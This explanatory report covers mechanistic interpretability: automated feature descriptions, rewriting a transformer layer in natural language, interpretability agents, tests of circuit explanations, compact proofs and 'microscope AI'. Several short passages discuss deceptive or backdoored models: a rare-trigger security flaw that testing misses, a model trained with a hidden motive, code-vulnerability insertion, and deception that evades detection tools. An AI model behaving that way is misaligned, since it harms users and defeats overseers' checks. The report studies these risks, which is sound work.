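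### Describing a neuron and scoring the description

Most automated work follows a loop from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* applied GPT-4 to the neurons of the older model GPT-2. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* sets out the three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with a neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
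2. Using only the description, GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a text.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations, and the closeness of the match is the description's score.

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text is "see you on Monday in May". GPT-4 would predict activity only at "Monday". If the neuron is also active at "May", perhaps because it responds to dates in general, the description gets a lower score.

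OpenAI ran this loop on all 307,200 neurons. A little over 1,000, about one in 300, got a description that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores rose when a stronger model wrote the descriptions, and when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its first attempt.

A high score shows that a description fits the text on which a neuron is active, but not what makes the neuron active or how it affects later layers. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that is active at full stops could help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-4 descriptions and found that even the most confident ones often failed to predict when the neuron was active, and that the neurons had little or no causal effect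 on the concepts they supposedly represented.

Later methods use more varied evidence. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), the model that writes the descriptions receives 40 passages for each feature, four from each of ten levels of activity. The variety matters because a feature's meaning can look clear in the passages that activate it most and much less clear in the rest. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* turned the process into free software for use on sparse autoencoders. By November 2026, Neuronpedia (2026), a public website for exploring the insides of models, listed 1.3 million community explanations.

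### Replacing feature detectors with sentences

If a description captures a feature fully, someone who reads it should be able to predict the feature's activity, and the predictions should work in place of the real thing. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried this on Pythia 160M, a language model with 160 million parameters:

1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer. It allows 32 features to be active on each token. They also gave it a direct linear path from input to output, which made the imitation more accurate.
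2. An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence description of every feature.
3. They took out the encoder, the part of the transcoder that detects features. In its place, the language model Llama 3 8B read a passage and one feature's description, and rated from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token. It did this for every feature.
4. They rescaled each feature's ratings so that the feature was active about as often and as strongly as usual, and kept the 32 highest values. The transcoder's original decoder then converted these into the layer's output.

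They measured the loss on 10,000 passages and converted it into pretraining compute recovered.

| Version of the model | Share of training needed for the same loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 100% |
| MLP layer replaced by the transcoder | About 25% |
| All the transcoder's detectors replaced by descriptions | 10–15% |
| Layer's output set to zero | Similar to the row above |
| Descriptions used without rescaling the ratings | Almost none |

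The percentages are approximate, because Pythia's loss on these passages did not fall steadily during training. But the comparison with deletion doesn't depend on them. A predictor that ignored the descriptions and predicted that every feature was inactive would have done only slightly worse.

Paulo and Belrose also tried replacing only the features with the highest-scoring descriptions. The loss was about the same as when they switched off an equal share of the transcoder. When they chose the features at random, replacing them raised the loss more than switching off the MLP did. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

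### Why a small error rate is too high

Paulo and Belrose blame the descriptions' low specificity, which is the share of inactive features that the predictor correctly predicts to be inactive. On any token, 32 features are active and 32,736 are not. Even at 99% specificity, the predictor would wrongly activate about 327 features, ten times the number that should be active. They measured a specificity of only about 80%.

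This table extends the calculation. The last column assumes that the predictor also finds all 32 active features, which is generous.

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Share of predicted activations that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 327 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 33 | 49% |
| 99.99% | 3 | 91% |

So a description that sounds right and is wrong on only one token in 100 is still far too vague. One-sentence descriptions tend to fail this way because many features are closely related. If one feature responds to American cities and another to American cities in sports reports, the description "names of American cities" will activate both.

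An average feature is active on only about one token in 1,000, so rescaling sets nearly all its predicted values to zero. This removes most of the false alarms, but also many correct predictions. Rescaling is also hard to calibrate, because a typical feature is active in only about ten of 10,000 passages. When Paulo and Belrose used the real distribution of activations instead of an estimate, the rewritten model did better than deletion. They expected calibrating on 100,000 passages to help in the same way, but could not afford to try it.

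Replacing features with explanations takes a lot of computation because a language model has to make a prediction for every feature on every token. For 10,000 tokens and 32,768 features, that is more than 327 million predictions. Each one replaces a simple calculation, in which the transcoder multiplies two lists of 768 numbers and adds up the results. Llama 3 8B, which made the predictions, has 50 times as many parameters as all of Pythia 160M. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, so a rewritten model would need 30 million predictions to produce one token.

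### What a stronger attempt could gain

There seems to be no published repeat of this experiment with a better model, but one would be worth doing. Llama 3 8B is weak by current standards, and a stronger model would probably write more precise descriptions and apply them more consistently. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing pairs of very similar features to the model that writes the descriptions, so that it describes how they differ. The descriptions could also be short programs, like those Hayes and colleagues used for attention heads, which would take much less compute to run.

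However, better descriptions can't raise fidelity above the transcoder's. Even if every prediction were perfect, replacing a single layer would set Pythia back to where it was 25% of the way through training. The decoder would still be a table of unexplained numbers, because the descriptions cover when a feature is active, not what it adds to the residual stream. The predictor also works from the text itself instead of the output of earlier layers, a weakness it shares with the attention programs.

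### Turning activations into text and back

The closest later work describes individual activations instead of features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation vector and writes a few fragments of text about it. The other tries to reconstruct the vector from that text alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

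This preserves much more of the original activations in text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* reports that about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations survives for three Claude models. The text also has some causal connection to behaviour. In one experiment, the description of an activation indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

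But the text can't stand in for the computation, because the original model has to produce the activation before anything can describe it. The local replacement models described earlier have the same limitation. The method also generates hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, either. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that text can identify an activation without explaining it, much as a shelf number identifies a library book without describing its subject. The reconstruction target doesn't require readable English. The text stays readable because training starts from summaries written by Claude and penalises departures from their style. Anthropic acknowledges that the descriptions sometimes contain invented details.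 For example, one description listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the context when it did not appear there.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found direct evidence that the two goals can conflict. They trained the method on Qwen3-8B and tested the text throughout training. Everything improved early on, but after the first 100 of 500 training steps, reconstruction kept getting better while the text became less useful for working out how the model had solved a maths problem or in which period someone had written a passage. They suggest that training favours whatever helps reconstruction most, which could include repeating the original text.

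Adding a reward for true statements during a short final stage of training reduced false claims, but applying it throughout training made the descriptions vague. Anyone who wants to rebuild a model from text would face this conflict, because the text that preserves the most information may not be the text that people understand best.

Still, the descriptions contain information about the model. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess things about writers, such as their native language. It usually did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writers' text. Anthropic also tested the method on a model trained to have a hidden motive. An investigator with the descriptions found the motive in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% without them.

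### Agents that search for features

In 2026, several teams tested whether AI agents can form hypotheses, design experiments and revise their conclusions, as researchers do, rather than only write descriptions from a fixed set of examples.

In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents a concept, such as Portuguese text, and asked them to find which of the 131,072 features in one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT best represents it. The agents wrote their own test passages and saw which features they activated. A good agent would include English passages about Portugal, to rule out features that respond to the topic instead of the language. For each of 20 concepts, the researchers compared each agent's choice with a reference feature that experts had selected.

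| Measure | Experts' feature | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prominence among all features on relevant text (100 = equal to the experts' feature) | 100 | 75.4 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Separation of relevant text from similar text | 98.9 | 92.9 (Kimi K3) |
| Effect on the model's output when strengthened | 57.8 | 31.5 (Grok 4.6) |
| Average of the three | 85.6 | 65.8 (Kimi K3) |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right text, but their features had much less influence on what the model wrote. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents. Their search tool reported only activations, so they couldn't try strengthening a feature before choosing it, while some of the experts' features came from a public list of features that people already used to steer the model. But Tan and colleagues also found that the agents often designed a sensible comparison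 and then misread the measurements.

### Agents that explain circuits

To rebuild a network, people need to know what its parts do together. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 circuits whose workings were already known. The circuits started as RASP programs compiled into networks with Tracr. Other researchers had then retrained the networks to make their weights look more natural while preserving each component's function.

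One circuit runs the program described earlier that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The agent receives five examples of inputs and outputs, and learns that the circuit consists of one MLP layer and one attention head. It should work out that the MLP detects "x" and that the head averages the result. For each component, it goes through the same procedure:

1. It measures the component's activations or attention patterns and summarises what it sees.
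2. It proposes a hypothesis about the component's job.
3. It designs an intervention that should support or refute the hypothesis, such as replacing the component's activations with those from another input, and writes code to run it.
4. If the result refutes the hypothesis, it tries again, up to three times in all.

At the end, the agent assigns each component to one of five categories, describes its job in words, and states what the whole circuit does. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the models on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

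| Model running the agent | Components in the right category | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuits whose task it identified | Code that ran without errors | Components correctly described in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

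These results are useful, but the tasks were easy in some ways. The average circuit had only two components, and the agent didn't have to find them. An agent that put every component in the most common category would have been right 44% of the time. An agent whose descriptions were all partly correct would get a description score of 0.5.

The hypotheses of the three stronger models almost always fitted their observations, but the models had trouble testing them. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half its code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote reliable code, but its tests were weaker. On Llama-3-8B, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated a component as a cause of the answer when the component's activity was only correlated with the answer. Gemini's descriptions were the best on the benchmark but the worst on Llama-3-8B, so scores on small artificial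 circuits may be a poor guide to performance on real ones.

An agent can also get the answer right without studying the network. When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage, GPT-5.4 still identified the task for 60% of circuits, down from 63%. They also gave 31 circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose programming agent, without telling it how to proceed. It identified as many tasks as their own agent did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal intervention on only 15 of the circuits, and for four others it inferred the answer from the examples without loading the network.

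### When the answer is already published

Researchers can test an agent without artificial circuits by comparing its conclusions with those of human experts. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for six published circuits, the largest of which has 64 attention heads. The agent used Claude Opus 4.1 and made an average of 14 tool calls per component. A second AI model judged whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

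The agent did fairly well, but no better than a much simpler system that gave the same model a fixed set of experimental results and had it write its answer in one go. Haklay and colleagues then examined what the scores meant.

One problem was that Claude could remember published work on the circuits. The best-known of the six circuits completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any data, it listed particular attention heads and their roles from the original paper. The problem would have been easy to miss, because during the experiment Claude hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and its answers were imperfect and mostly used different terms. For some less familiar circuits, it could guess a plausible mechanism from the task alone.

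The researchers tested how much the agent relied on evidence by mixing its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Performance hardly changed until shuffled data made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then fell sharply. The agent must therefore have used the results to some extent. It may have tolerated smaller amounts of shuffled data because it could still recognise the pattern, or because it filled in the gaps from memory.

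The published answers weren't always reliable either. Experts had described one head in Pythia 160M as attending to the previous token. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the experts about this head would lose marks.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no expert answer. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The researchers can use this to check whether an agent has grouped interchangeable heads, with a score that runs from −1 to 1. For the Mary-and-John circuit in GPT-2, the experts' grouping scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. By this measure, the agent found some real structure, but much less than the experts did. The test covers only the grouping, so an agent could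 group the right heads and still describe their job wrongly.

### Labour, units or checking?

AI models have improved quickly at writing code and running experiments, and some of that should carry over to interpretability. Tan and colleagues found that agents' scores rose with the models' general ability, with a rank correlation of 0.8. Programming errors held back GPT-5.4, and newer models make that kind of error less often. Human labour already limits feature labelling and routine experiments much less than it did in 2023.

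Costs are falling too, though a cheaper process can also favour the wrong features. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied a model that predicts protein structure. They looked first at features that reappeared when they retrained the autoencoder. This cut the cost of finding each interpretable feature by a factor of 5.2, but missed almost half of the interpretable features. Their AI judge also strongly favoured features that respond to a single type of amino acid. A simple filter for such features worked even better than their method, so the savings partly reflected the judge's bias.

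More capable describers won't help much if the things they describe have no short description. *NeuronScope* (2026) reports a neuron that needed more than a dozen separate descriptions, including the symbol "#", a closing curly bracket and the start of a line of code. Sparse features are meant to solve this problem, but they can have hidden gaps, like the American-cities feature that doesn't respond to New York. *DECODE* (2026) points out that such a feature looks clear when an evaluator considers it alone, so scoring features one at a time misses the gap.

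It can also be hard to tell whether a low score comes from a muddled feature or a poor description of a clear one. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues for measuring the features directly, because the prompts and settings used to write descriptions affect the result. Researchers would need both kinds of measurement to tell whether the features or the descriptions are the bottleneck.

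Checking the explanations is probably the most urgent problem, because it can get harder as the AI systems writing them improve. A stronger system will remember more papers and make better guesses, so its score on known circuits could rise even if its experiments don't improve. For a newly studied model, there is no published answer to compare with, and a fluent but mistaken description may look just like a correct one.

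Paulo and Belrose's experiment is a useful check even though the rewritten layer failed. It doesn't depend on expert answers, and an agent can't pass by remembering a paper. It also tests descriptions together, so small errors that look harmless in a single feature show up in the loss. Running it on every feature is very expensive, but researchers could replace a random sample of features and see whether the descriptions work better than switching those features off, which the descriptions in 2025 did not.

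## How can anyone check that a rebuilt system behaves like the original?

Nobody can yet guarantee that a rebuilt language model will behave like the original. Researchers can measure how often the two agree on a sample of inputs, but high average agreement can hide the differences that matter most. They can also test an explanation of a network by interfering with the network, though wrong explanations sometimes pass. Proofs give much stronger assurance, but people have produced them mainly for short programs and very small networks.

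### What an average hides

The best Qwen-3 replacements have a reported 98.7% token agreement with the original. If errors are independent, a replacement has about a 27% chance (0.987¹⁰⁰) of matching the original on 100 tokens in a row, and about a 1 in 700 chance on 500. For a 90% chance of matching on 1,000 tokens in a row, it could disagree only about once in 9,500 tokens.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. They may cluster in difficult passages, so that some answers match exactly and others diverge early. Once the systems write different tokens, they are continuing different texts, so comparing their later tokens one by one is not very informative.

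A rebuilt system can disagree with the original without making a mistake. If the original gives "big" a probability of 51% and "large" 49%, it does no harm for the rebuilt system to rate "large" as slightly more likely. The rebuilt system may even be right where the original is wrong. Someone therefore has to judge the finished answers, for example by running the code that each system writes.

Average loss and random testing can both miss rare differences in behaviour. Suppose that a rebuilt system inserts a security flaw into the code it writes on one input in a million, where the original would not, and that its loss on that input is 10 points higher. This raises the average loss by only 0.00001. Random testing would probably miss the flaw too, since a test with 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of including such an input, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 3 million inputs.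 The behaviour may also be more common in use than in testing, because an attacker who knows the trigger can use it at any time.

### Removing everything outside a circuit

A correct explanation of a network would give people a reason to expect the rebuilt system to match the original on untested inputs. The most common check is to keep the proposed circuit and ablate the rest of the network. Researchers ablate it by setting its activations to zero or an average, or by replacing them with activations from another input, which they call resampling.

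*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 completes with a number above 17. To test a proposed circuit, researchers replace the activations outside it with those from a similar sentence whose first year ends in 01, so almost any later year in the century would fit. If the circuit is the right one, the model should still complete the original sentence with a number above 17.

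The choice of replacement matters because a later layer might not use the information in an activation but still depend on its usual size. Setting the activation to zero could then break the model even if the explanation is right. Redwood Research therefore prefers resampling in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), which removes the link to the current input but keeps each activation realistic.

Resampling isn't always better, though. When Conmy and colleagues tested their automatic search on two networks compiled with Tracr, it did poorly with resampling but recovered both circuits perfectly with zeros. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case where the two methods disagreed completely about the same neurons in a pretrained language model. So a circuit that passes one version of the test may fail another.

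High scores also mean little without a comparison. Shi and colleagues describe sparse autoencoders whose feature directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Causal scrubbing

Ablation tests whether a circuit is sufficient, but not whether people have correctly described what its parts do. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing tests the description as well.

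Suppose a network reads three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C does nothing useful, and a final part combines A and B. Take the input 5, 6, 7. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can make these swaps without changing the answer:

- A's activation can come from any input whose first number is greater than 3, such as 8, 0, 4.
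- B's activation can come from any input whose second number is greater than 3, such as 1, 9, 2.
- C's activation can come from any input at all.

Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once. It works backwards from the output, chooses replacements at random and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. When the researchers tested the claim that three attention heads pass the important information to the output, the model kept 93% of its performance. When they added claims about how those heads get their information, it kept 72%. A two-layer language model kept only 35% when they tested the usual account of the induction circuit, and they had to let information flow through several more paths to reach 86%.

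These percentages are hard to interpret. On this scale, 0% is the loss of a confident model scored against shuffled answers, which is very easy to beat. The bracket checker that scored 72% had a higher loss than a program that ignores its input and always gives the same odds. One of the researchers later wrote that they didn't really know what the numbers meant, and suggested judging explanations by whether people can use them, for example to find inputs that make the model fail.

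A false hypothesis can also get a perfect score if its errors cancel out. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which a program should add up a list whose last number is always 1 or −1. The program's answer is always 2 too high. Someone wrongly claims that it ignores the last number, so causal scrubbing replaces that number at random:

| Real last number | Replacement | Error after the swap |
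|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false claim passes. Checking the error on each input separately would expose it.

Causal scrubbing can't reject a hypothesis that gives the right outputs on all the test data but describes the wrong algorithm. This harder case matters because that algorithm may behave differently from the network's on new inputs. Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary add detail to the hypothesis wherever this does the most damage, which is similar to the adversarial ablations in parameter decomposition.

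### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Researchers also use these tests to choose between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that the usual score often ranks the worse of two circuits higher, even when both are the same size.

They used 14 tasks. Four came from pretrained language models with published circuits, and ten from small artificial models whose circuits were already known. They measured each circuit in two ways:

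1. The score was the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's on 100 prompts. They calculated it separately with zeros, averages and resampled activations outside the circuit.
2. The behaviour test was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, always with resampling. (For the task about years, they counted correct answers instead.)

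The circuits for the language models came from four automatic search methods. With resampling, the circuit with the better score did worse on the behaviour test in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Most of these mistakes were small, with an average loss of about one or two percentage points. With zeros, the score was wrong in 38% to 44% of pairs, and the average loss rose to nearly 12 points for one method.

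The worst errors came from the artificial models. For one of them, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with versions that had some parts swapped for others. With zeros, the worse circuit got the better score in 72% of these comparisons, and the circuits with better scores were on average 61 points worse.

They suspected that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit works. A circuit may score well because it works with the replaced signals, even if it describes the normal model poorly. To test this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 cases where the choice had been wrong, which corrected the ranking in 96. Restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of connections was enough in 60 of those. They tried up to 50 combinations per case, so luck may have helped, but each correction also had to work on a second set of prompts.

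The study doesn't directly measure whether a circuit is the model's true mechanism, because the behaviour test also replaces signals outside the circuit. The two measures can also be expected to disagree sometimes, since a small change in probabilities can flip an answer and a larger one can leave it unchanged. But the large errors with zeros are hard to dismiss, and they mean a better search method won't help if it optimizes the wrong score.

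### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model can match the original almost perfectly on familiar data and still behave differently on other data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The model has to close the most recent open bracket first, so "( [" needs "]" before ")".

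They then simplified the query and key vectors that determine where an attention head attends. One method kept only the few directions in which the vectors varied most across 1,000 training examples. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

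The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, and lost finer details. The coarse information was enough to handle the familiar patterns. Transcoders could have a similar weakness, since researchers also fit them to a sample of activations.

A second kind of simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns. When brackets were nested more deeply than in training, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Using it to predict the original's accuracy on those deeper brackets would therefore give an estimate that is slightly too high.

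The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplifying one attention head, which appears to be part of an induction circuit, reduced agreement with the original to 75% on names that had appeared earlier in a Java program. In other programming languages, agreement on such names fell as low as 61%. The researchers found no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, so a model that passes one test with unfamiliar data may fail another. These experiments simplified only one component at a time, while a rebuilt system would change many.

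### Several explanations of one network

Even a perfect score doesn't show that an explanation is the only one that fits. A common example is XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. People can describe it as "at least one is 1, but not both" or as "the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse". The two descriptions use different steps but always give the same answer.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly on their own, and an average of 536 ways to interpret each one as a series of logical steps. When they widened each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of valid interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network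 on several functions at once reduced the number, but not to one.

There is some evidence of the same problem in language models. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 picks the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences. They searched for one circuit, then for a second that overlapped with it as little as possible. Each contained about 4% of the model's connections. With the rest set to zero, the model ranked the correct name above the other one every time. Of the 2,351 connections in at least one of the circuits, 96 were in both.

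This doesn't prove that GPT-2 normally uses both circuits. They only had to choose between two names, and pruning can create behaviour that the full model lacks, as Drori's nonsense rule showed. When Chen and colleagues removed either circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though almost all of the other circuit remained. So neither circuit seems to be a backup that works whenever the other is missing. But real models can have parallel routes to an answer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer at the same time.

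This may not matter if people intend to run the rebuilt system, since they need only one that works. Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar view, that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the network. For XOR, choosing either description is harmless, because there are only four possible inputs and both descriptions are right on all of them.

When people can't test every input, two circuits that agree on all the test prompts may disagree on others, as Drori's pronoun circuits did. The test results then give no reason to prefer either circuit, so builders would need broader tests or a proof that the system they chose works on the remaining inputs.

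### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of how small transformers work to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy. They trained 151 one-layer models to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. These models attend much more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

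There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The simplest proof runs the model on every one and counts the correct answers. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no understanding and would be hopeless for a larger model. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for proofs that need less computation:

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
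| Run the model on every list | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Check only lists with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the full explanation (one of the best versions) | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second method works because an attention head averages information from different positions. If the model is right on [10, 10, 50, 20], [30, 30, 50, 20] and a few similar lists, it must also be right on [10, 30, 50, 20], so the proof can skip that list.

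The third method uses the model's rule for attending to numbers. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. So if a list of four numbers contains one 50 and the other three are 45 or less, the 50 gets more than 99% of the attention. This holds for all 97,336 combinations of the other three numbers, so the proof can treat them together, and better understanding shortens a proof by showing which cases can be safely grouped like this.

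The models' real accuracy is 99.92%, but the proof guarantees only 70.2% because the explanation is approximate, and a proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as possible. Models that followed the simple attention rule more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same kind. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a short proof and a tight bound.

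The main obstacle to using this on larger models is the build-up of small errors. Suppose 10,000 parts of a network each add an error of 0.01, equally likely to be positive or negative. The errors mostly cancel, leaving a total of typically about 1, but a proof that doesn't account for their directions has to allow for a total of 100. Gross and colleagues met this problem even with one layer. The error was small when they approximated a combined attention matrix, but when they separately approximated the matrices that make it up, the worst-case error was so much larger that the guarantee became useless.

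They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, proofs for deep networks may stay either very long or very weak. One alternative is to estimate typical behaviour instead of proving a worst-case bound, as ARC does with its mechanistic estimates, but this gives no guarantee. The models also lacked the MLP layers and layer normalisation that ordinary language models have.

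Even a successful proof of this kind guarantees only average accuracy. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the model could still be wrong on almost 800,000 lists. To rule out a rare failure, the proof would have to cover every input that could cause it.

### Matching the original or meeting a specification

Gross and colleagues prove that a model gives the right answer, not that it agrees with another model. A rebuilt system can be more accurate than another and still be a worse copy of the original. Suppose each input has one right answer, and the original network is right on 95% of inputs. A rebuilt system that is always right agrees with the original on only 95% of inputs. Another that agrees with the original on 99% of inputs is a closer copy, but its own accuracy is between 94% and 96%.

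A rebuilt system's reliability depends on whether it meets a specification of what it should do, regardless of what the original did. A perfect copy of a model with a hidden flaw has the same flaw. By contrast, the proof that MIPS's extracted program adds binary numbers correctly would hold even if the original network made mistakes.

Nobody can write a full specification for a general language model. People can define the largest of four numbers exactly, but they can't do the same for a good answer to a request for advice. For such tasks, the original model's track record is some of the best evidence available. If it has worked well on a wide range of requests, a system that closely matches it will probably work well on similar ones. The results on simplified models are a reason not to assume the same for unfamiliar requests.

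Builders could combine the standards by matching the original for general ability and writing specifications for the few things the system must never do, such as sending stored passwords to an outside address. Such a rule has to hold on every input, so a high average score isn't enough. Builders would have to prove that the rule holds or add a separate safeguard that blocks the action.

People who want to audit the original need a copy that reproduces its mistakes, because a corrected version could lack the fault they are looking for.

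## Can a network's knowledge be used without running it?

A network's knowledge can be used without running it in a few narrow cases. Researchers have turned what one network learned into a physics formula that predicts unfamiliar data better than the network does. Others used a medical model to design a simple blood-test classifier that works without the model, though they have tested it on only 25 people. In each case, the researchers extracted one regularity and left the rest of the network unexplained.

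### Microscope AI

Chris Olah uses the term "microscope AI" for training a model to make predictions, studying what it has learned, and letting people decide what to do with that knowledge. It is his alternative to agents, which take actions in the world and which many safety researchers assume advanced AI will consist of. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described microscope AI in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a post based on conversations with Olah.

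Olah explains the idea with Google Translate. Its users want translations, but a microscope would show them what the system has learned about language, which might include patterns that no linguist has noticed.

Hubinger later reduced the proposal to two steps in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020):

1. Train a predictive model, and use interpretability tools to check that it only predicts and does not search for ways to achieve a goal.
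2. Use the same tools to find out what the model has learned, and use that knowledge to guide human decisions.

A model that nobody deploys can't take harmful actions in the world. The model described earlier that inserted vulnerabilities into code in 2024 would do no damage if nobody used its code. But several risks remain:

- The check in the first step may fail. Hubinger points out that a model that can predict the best action in a given situation probably has to do some planning itself, so it may be impossible to separate prediction from goal-seeking. A model could also become deceptive before the tools detect any planning.
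- The knowledge itself can be dangerous. A biology model might teach people how to make a virus more contagious, and once they have written that down, safeguards on the model no longer help.
- People can misinterpret the model. They can also interpret it correctly and still learn something false, if the model has picked up a coincidence in its training data.

Researchers still have to run the model while they study it. They only avoid relying on it afterwards.

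### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a system from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which judges positions, with a search through possible moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for ideas that people don't have.

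They represented each concept as a vector, *v*, and found it in four steps:

1. They took a position and compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines from its search.
2. They looked for a vector with few nonzero entries that gives the preferred line the higher score at each step. The score is the dot product of *v* with the network's activations. As an invented example, suppose the activations are (3, 1) and then (4, 2) on the preferred line, and (2, 5) and then (1, 3) on a worse one. The vector (1, 0) works, because it scores the first line 3 and 4 and the second 2 and 1.
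3. They kept the concept only if another AI agent could learn it. After training on positions that illustrate the concept, the agent had to play similar positions better.
4. They kept it only if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games.

One of the concepts involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In the example position, most players would continue their attack on a weakened king. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the far side. This plan is slow, but it is the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying, so they used puzzles to teach them.

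Their pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three stages. The players first solved puzzles on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice. These are the results from the 2023 preprint by Schut and colleagues:

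| Player | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

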